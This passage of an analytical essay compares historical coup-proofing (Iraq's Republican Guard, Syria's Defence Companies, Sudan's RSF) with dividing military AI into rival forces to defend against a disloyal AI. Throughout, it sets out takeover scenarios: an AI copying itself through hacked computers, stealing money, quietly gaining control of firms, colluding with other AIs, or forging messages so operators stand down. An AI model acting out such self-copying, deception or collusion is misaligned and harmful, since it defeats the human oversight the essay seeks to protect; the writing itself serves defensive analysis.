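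An attacker can also have several plans. Ten independent plans with a 17% chance each would give it about an 84% chance that at least one worked. But it would have to try them all before a failure exposed it, and plans are seldom independent. If most of them need large numbers of robots, for example, defenders could obstruct most of them by closely watching robot factories. The argument that an attacker needs only one success is strongest for biology, where one release could do irreversible harm. Defenders with limited resources should therefore give priority to attacks that could succeed alone and to steps that many plans share.

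### Obeying the law

Another argument for attackers having the advantage is that they can ignore laws defenders have to obey. A disloyal AI could break into computers to copy itself, or steal money and use it to hire people. Defenders' AI works for companies or governments that a court can punish, so it can't simply break into a stranger's computer to delete a copy. Similarly, a vaccine that spreads from person to person might stop an engineered pathogen quickly, but only by vaccinating people who never agreed to it.

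The restrictions can slow defenders even when no one is breaking the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors where reliability is essential. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a standard, because it can try another tool if one fails.

But defenders can do a lot legally. Hugging Face could cut off the agents in its own network, and OpenAI could stop its own model, without anyone's permission. Data centre owners can switch off a customer who breaks their rules. Defenders can also raise money openly, ask the police for help and warn the public, all of which would be much harder for an AI in hiding.

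Governments can authorise defenders to act on other people's computers. In April 2021 a court let the FBI remove malicious code from hundreds of American computers that ran Microsoft's email software, without asking the owners first. A government could set out similar powers for an AI emergency in advance, including who may use them and when they end. Waiting for a court might take days that the defenders don't have, but permanent powers to enter any computer would help anyone who took over the defence, including a disloyal AI.

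An attacker that breaks no laws until late in its plan would be harder to deal with. It could buy companies, win contracts and give good advice, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027, and defenders would have no legal grounds to stop it. Their AI might detect that one system was gaining too much control, but people would need a rule against such concentration before they could act on the warning. Competition authorities already review mergers for a similar reason, but they look at ownership and might not notice that several separate firms had handed their decisions to the same model.

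## Rival security forces as a model for AI defence

Governments have long depended on soldiers who could overthrow them. Some rulers have responded by dividing their soldiers into rival forces, and several people have suggested doing the same with military AI. The history of rival forces gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of dividing military AI this way.

Much of the evidence comes from the Middle East. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) reported 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of which succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who took power there in November 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in office when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats.

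### How a regime guards against its guards

Quinlivan uses "coup-proofing" to mean everything a regime does to prevent a military coup. Asad, Saddam and the Saudi royal family gave critical posts to people with special loyalties, usually of family, tribe or religion. They ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another, and they spent heavily on all of this. They also built a parallel army to counterbalance the regular one.

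Quinlivan thinks a parallel army must be strong enough to fight, and perhaps defeat, disloyal units near the places that would decide a coup, above all in the capital. It doesn't need to be as large as the regular army or able to beat it in a civil war, but it does need heavy weapons, confidence that it can face the army, and a chain of command to the ruler that bypasses the defence ministry.

These regimes also trained their regular officers well, which may have protected them, though it looks like a mistake. A skilled officer knows how much force a plan requires and will want several times the strength of any guard force in the way, which means bringing more units into the plot. Suppose every pair of units has to exchange messages, and each pair has a 2% chance of giving the plot away. With three units there are three pairs and about a 6% chance of exposure, while with ten units there are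 45 pairs and about a 60% chance.

### Iraq's layers of protection

In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the Iraqi regime's only security chief, almost carried out a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. In response, the regime created several agencies with overlapping duties. One of them, the Military Security Service, had about 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces.

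The Republican Guard, a small force based in the capital before 1968, became the main parallel army. Saddam filled it with members of the ruling Baath Party and increasingly with men from his home town, Tikrit. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Guard was still about the size of a large brigade, and Saddam kept it out of the invasion. When the army failed to clear the city of Khorramshahr, the regime sent in the Guard but returned one unit to Baghdad to protect itself.

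The Guard grew to 28 brigades after Saddam and his commanders concluded in 1987 that their defensive strategy might lose the war. Tikrit couldn't supply that many soldiers. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 people to supply 10,000 soldiers, even if every man aged 20 to 39 serves. The regime therefore recruited from other communities, transferred good officers from the army and drafted college students, which made the Guard stronger but loosened its personal ties to Saddam.

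After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Saddam created the Special Republican Guard within the Republican Guard to protect him from every other force, including the ordinary Republican Guard. His son Qusay later oversaw both. By 1998 the regular army had 18 divisions, the Republican Guard six, and the Special Republican Guard four brigades. The regime kept most of the army near the borders and invasion routes, and its most trusted units near Baghdad.

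Saudi Arabia arranged its forces similarly. Its National Guard recruits from tribes that supported the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929. Large National Guard bases stand between the capital and the regular army, which is based near the borders.

Iraq's system of rival security forces faced its hardest test in March 1991, when regular soldiers retreating from Kuwait rebelled around Basra. The revolt took six days to reach Karbala, just south of Baghdad, but the capital stayed quiet. At least two Republican Guard brigades had been there in January, and the police and security services remained at their posts. Quinlivan points out that much of Baghdad's middle class depended on the regime for a living, so the Guard probably wasn't the only reason the city didn't rebel.

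### When the counterweight is the threat

In Syria the danger came from a parallel force, the Defence Companies, which Asad had created to protect airfields and government buildings. His brother Rifaat commanded them, and by late 1983 they had four brigades, more than any other force in Damascus. Asad fell ill that year and began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him.

Asad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to support the Republican Guard. From 26 February to 30 March 1984, the two sides tested each other's resolve. Religious leaders of one Alawite community reportedly ordered their followers to leave the Defence Companies. Asad and Rifaat then met, and Rifaat backed down. Asad later sent him abroad and reduced his force.

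Asad might have lost if he had had only the army and the Defence Companies. He could stop one parallel force because he had others, each with a commander loyal to him. This matters for AI because the system people choose to guard against a defector could itself defect.

### Fewer successes but no fewer attempts

Coup-proofing looks more reliable than it is when judged only by regimes that survived. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies. She found that counterbalancing the military with rival security forces makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but she found no association with fewer attempts. Creating a new security force increased the odds of an attempt the following year.

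Counterbalancing might defeat a coup by making it harder for separate forces to plot together, or by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. De Bruin found that resistance mattered more. Members of a presidential guard have a lot to lose if a coup succeeds because they can expect the new government to demote or disband them.

De Bruin developed the argument in a 2020 book. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but she found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Leaders who fear a coup are more likely to create a new force, and De Bruin acknowledged that her data could not rule out this explanation for the extra attempts.

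A new guard force could make a ruler less safe at first but safer later. As an invented example, suppose plotters attempt a coup in 4% of years and succeed half the time, so the ruler has a 2% chance of being overthrown each year. The new force cuts the success rate to 30% but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. The ruler's chance of being overthrown is then 2.4% in that year and 1.2% in each later year, so the total risk over the first two years is lower than without the force.

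Other researchers disagree about how much coup-proofing achieves. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which uses a global sample from 1961 to 2000, concludes that counterbalancing is effective. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* is less favourable, finding that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became less common from 1950 to 2013 but the risk to long-serving rulers remained high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best method depends on whether the plotters are senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers, because the two groups have different motives and opportunities.

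### Joining the side that looks likely to win

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who studied Ghana's coups, argued in his 2014 book *Seizing Power* that a coup is mainly a problem of coordination. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and ending up on the losing side, so they try to join whichever side they expect the others to join. Plotters therefore try to seize radio stations and announce that they have already won.

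Suppose a commander values a government victory at 1, a plotters' victory at 0.6 if he has joined them, and being on the losing side at 0. He should join the plotters once he thinks their chance of winning is above about 63%. A rumour that raises his estimate from 60% to 65% would change his decision, and his defection would make the plotters look more likely to win to the next commander.

On 23 February 1981, Spanish Civil Guards took parliament hostage and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Many other commanders waited to see what would happen. Early the next morning King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to uphold the constitution, and the coup collapsed within hours.

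Counterbalancing can interrupt a rush to the winning side, because a force that expects the plotters to disband it has less reason to join them. But this works only if the force's future depends on the ruler. If it thinks the ruler will fall anyway, it may do better by helping to remove him.

### Sudan's two armies

Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled Sudan since a 1989 coup, lost power in this way. In 2013 his government formed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) from militias that had fought for it in Darfur. The RSF, commanded by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, had its own recruits and leaders and earned its own money from gold and from sending fighters to the war in Yemen.

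In April 2019, after months of mass protests, the army removed Bashir. The RSF, which was supposed to protect him, sided with the generals. In October 2021 the two forces cooperated again to overthrow the transitional government in which they shared power with civilians. Until then they had gained more from working together than from checking each other.

The army and the RSF fell out over a December 2022 agreement to merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted the merger to take about two years, while the RSF wanted ten, and they also disagreed about who would command the combined force. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. The war has since killed at least tens of thousands of people and driven more than ten million from their homes.

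A guard force's interest in resisting a coup also gives it a reason to resist its own abolition. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that armed counterweights make a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that turned into a war. Rulers may accept this risk to avoid losing power, but the population may not.

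Dworschak's *Jumping on the Bandwagon* examines whether security forces join mass uprisings. Earlier research found that splitting the forces into parallel units makes them more likely to join, because it weakens oversight and creates grievances. Dworschak argues that the effect depends on why the state split them. A force with a specialised job may have less cause for resentment than one that exists only because the ruler distrusts the army.

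### What rival forces cost in battle

Dividing an army also weakens it against foreign enemies. Shortly before Syria and Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, both received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its T-62s to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave most of its T-62s to the Republican Guards and two divisions held in reserve, so its first assault had the advantage of surprise but not the best tanks. Quinlivan writes that the Guards seem to have lost much of their T-62s on the third day, in an attack by two battalions.

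Keeping rival forces also led to poor coordination. Iraq's chief of staff at the time said the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. Quinlivan thinks that parallel units can be very good individually, but that separate chains of command make them hard to use well together.

Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) found a similar pattern in wars between states from 1967 to 1999, where countries that did more coup-proofing than their opponents tended to fight less effectively. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge blames poor battlefield performance on practices such as promoting officers for loyalty, restricting realistic training and preventing units from sharing information. Iraqi units fought much better late in the war with Iran, after Saddam relaxed some of these restrictions.

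Defenders' AI would face a similar trade-off. Keeping systems apart to prevent collusion, as Drexler suggests, could leave one that detected an intrusion with no quick way to warn the others. Passing warnings through people would preserve some cooperation but add delay.

### An AI version of the divided army

Most features of a divided army have a rough equivalent for AI:

| In human forces | For AI |
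|---|---|
| Recruits from different tribes or regions | Models from different developers, with as little shared training as possible |
| Commanders who report to the ruler separately | Separate human operators, who alone can update or redirect each system |
| The army near the borders and the guard near the capital | Separate computers and power supplies, with one system protecting the most important data centres and command networks |
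| Security agencies that watch the army and each other | Monitors from other developers that report directly to people |
| Heavy weapons for the guard | Enough computing power and equipment to resist without help |

In the 100-unit example, the defenders had 15 units left against the attacker's 30. They would lose an open war, but a guard force doesn't have to win one. If only 12 of the attacker's units could reach the places that would decide the outcome, 15 defending units already stationed there might hold them until help arrived. This defence is more plausible against drones, which have to travel, than against hacking tools.

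How many forces there are makes a large difference. Suppose each force is the same size and has an independent 10% chance of defecting, and that all the defectors join together:

| Number of forces | At least one defects | Defectors equal the loyal forces | Defectors outnumber the loyal forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | – | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | – | 0.9% |

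Dividing the AI into separate forces makes it more likely that at least one will defect but less likely that the defectors will win. With two forces, nearly every defection leads to a fight between equals, roughly as in Sudan since 2023. With three, a lone defector faces two loyal forces. But if all the forces share a flaw that makes them defect together, the defectors win 10% of the time, however many forces there are. Several models from one developer could share such a flaw, like guard forces recruited from one town, and even models from different developers tend to share some mistakes.

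Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommended something close to a divided army in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They were mainly worried about a few people using AI to seize power, who would not need to persuade human soldiers if they had AI ones. They proposed that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that no single person direct enough of it to carry out a coup.

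In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Finnveden doubted that local AI police forces could provide the balance Buterin wanted, since they would probably be no match for a national army run by AI. He thought people could push for several independent militaries inside the national one. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build its forces to withstand the defection of all of OpenBrain's AIs. He expected that it wouldn't do so in his scenario, because this would slow it down in the race with China, its leaders already believed the AIs were aligned, and the AIs would use their superhuman political skills to steer the decision.

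The Pentagon stopped relying on a single company's models in 2026, but this is only a small step towards a divided force. Using several companies' models lets the military replace one that stops working. To counterbalance each other, the models would also need separate machines and operators, and authority to resist one another's attacks. If they share a system, whoever controls it can switch them all off.

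*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from research suggesting that dictators who divide their security forces risk retaliation from the army, which makes the timing of the change essential. A loyal AI would have no reason to resent a new rival, but a disloyal one already in control of an army would see its chance of success falling and might attack before the rival was ready. Governments would therefore do better to divide the work from the start than to add a second system once they had begun to suspect the first.

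### Where the comparison breaks

#### Copies and recruits

Plotters in a human army need many people to cooperate, and anyone they approach can refuse or inform on them. Rifaat apparently lost some of his soldiers because their religious leaders told them to leave. An AI force might consist of thousands of copies of one model, which could reach the same decision without communicating. In the earlier calculation, a plot among ten human units had 45 pairs that might expose it, but a plot among ten drone brigades running on one model might have none. Quinlivan's argument about exposure would apply only where different models had to plot together.

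The ability to copy a model can also help defenders. When the Guard needed more men than Tikrit could supply, Saddam had to recruit strangers. A government that trusted a model could run as many copies as its hardware allowed without recruiting anyone it trusted less, but this would help only if the model deserved that trust.

#### Loyalty without pay

Members of Saddam's security services had money and privileges to protect. Many had taken part in the regime's crimes, and they could expect little mercy if it fell. De Bruin's counterweights resist coups out of similar self-interest. Apart from the deals that people might offer a disloyal system, a government couldn't use self-interest to secure an AI's loyalty. The government would have to rely on training, and pay could not make up for failed training.

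Unlike Singh's soldiers, a loyal AI wouldn't need to care which side was likely to win, so it could continue to resist when human troops would have surrendered. The weak point would be the people in charge of it, who might order it to stand down if they believed the war was lost. An attacker could try to convince them of this with forged messages or videos.

Protecting the people who give orders would therefore be as important as protecting the machines. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader, and that presidential guards seemed to make capture less likely. Commanders of AI forces would need a secure way to send orders, with digital signatures that an attacker couldn't forge. A signature would show that the sender had the right key, but not that they were free to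 refuse.

#### Speed and judgement

The confrontation in Damascus lasted 33 days, which gave soldiers time to leave and two brothers time to meet. AI forces could act within hours, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and their automatic defences could turn a false alarm into a battle. Governments could reduce this risk by letting each force defend its own computers and bases automatically but requiring a person's approval for any attack on the other. But a disloyal force would ignore the rule, and the loyal force would have to wait for permission to strike back.

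People might also be unable to tell which force had defected, as Finnveden feared. Asad knew his brother and had chosen the commanders he called on, so he had some idea whom to trust. If two AI forces accused each other of disloyalty, a president might do little better than guess. A third force could break the tie, but only if it was loyal and had reached its conclusion independently.

Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence, doubts that AI systems in hostile countries' armies would check one another as reliably as the armies themselves might. Hostile armies recruit separately and have strong reasons to watch one another, but she expects companies to train the AI in every country's army in broadly similar ways. The American and Chinese systems could therefore both be misaligned and cooperate against both governments, as they do in AI 2027.

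Sudan's two forces did something like this on a smaller scale when they joined against Bashir and later against the civilians. The danger depends on both systems being disloyal, which is less likely if their developers really train them differently. National rivalry might help keep the training different, but it also gives each country a reason to copy whatever works for the other and to put the strongest model in charge before anyone has time to test it.
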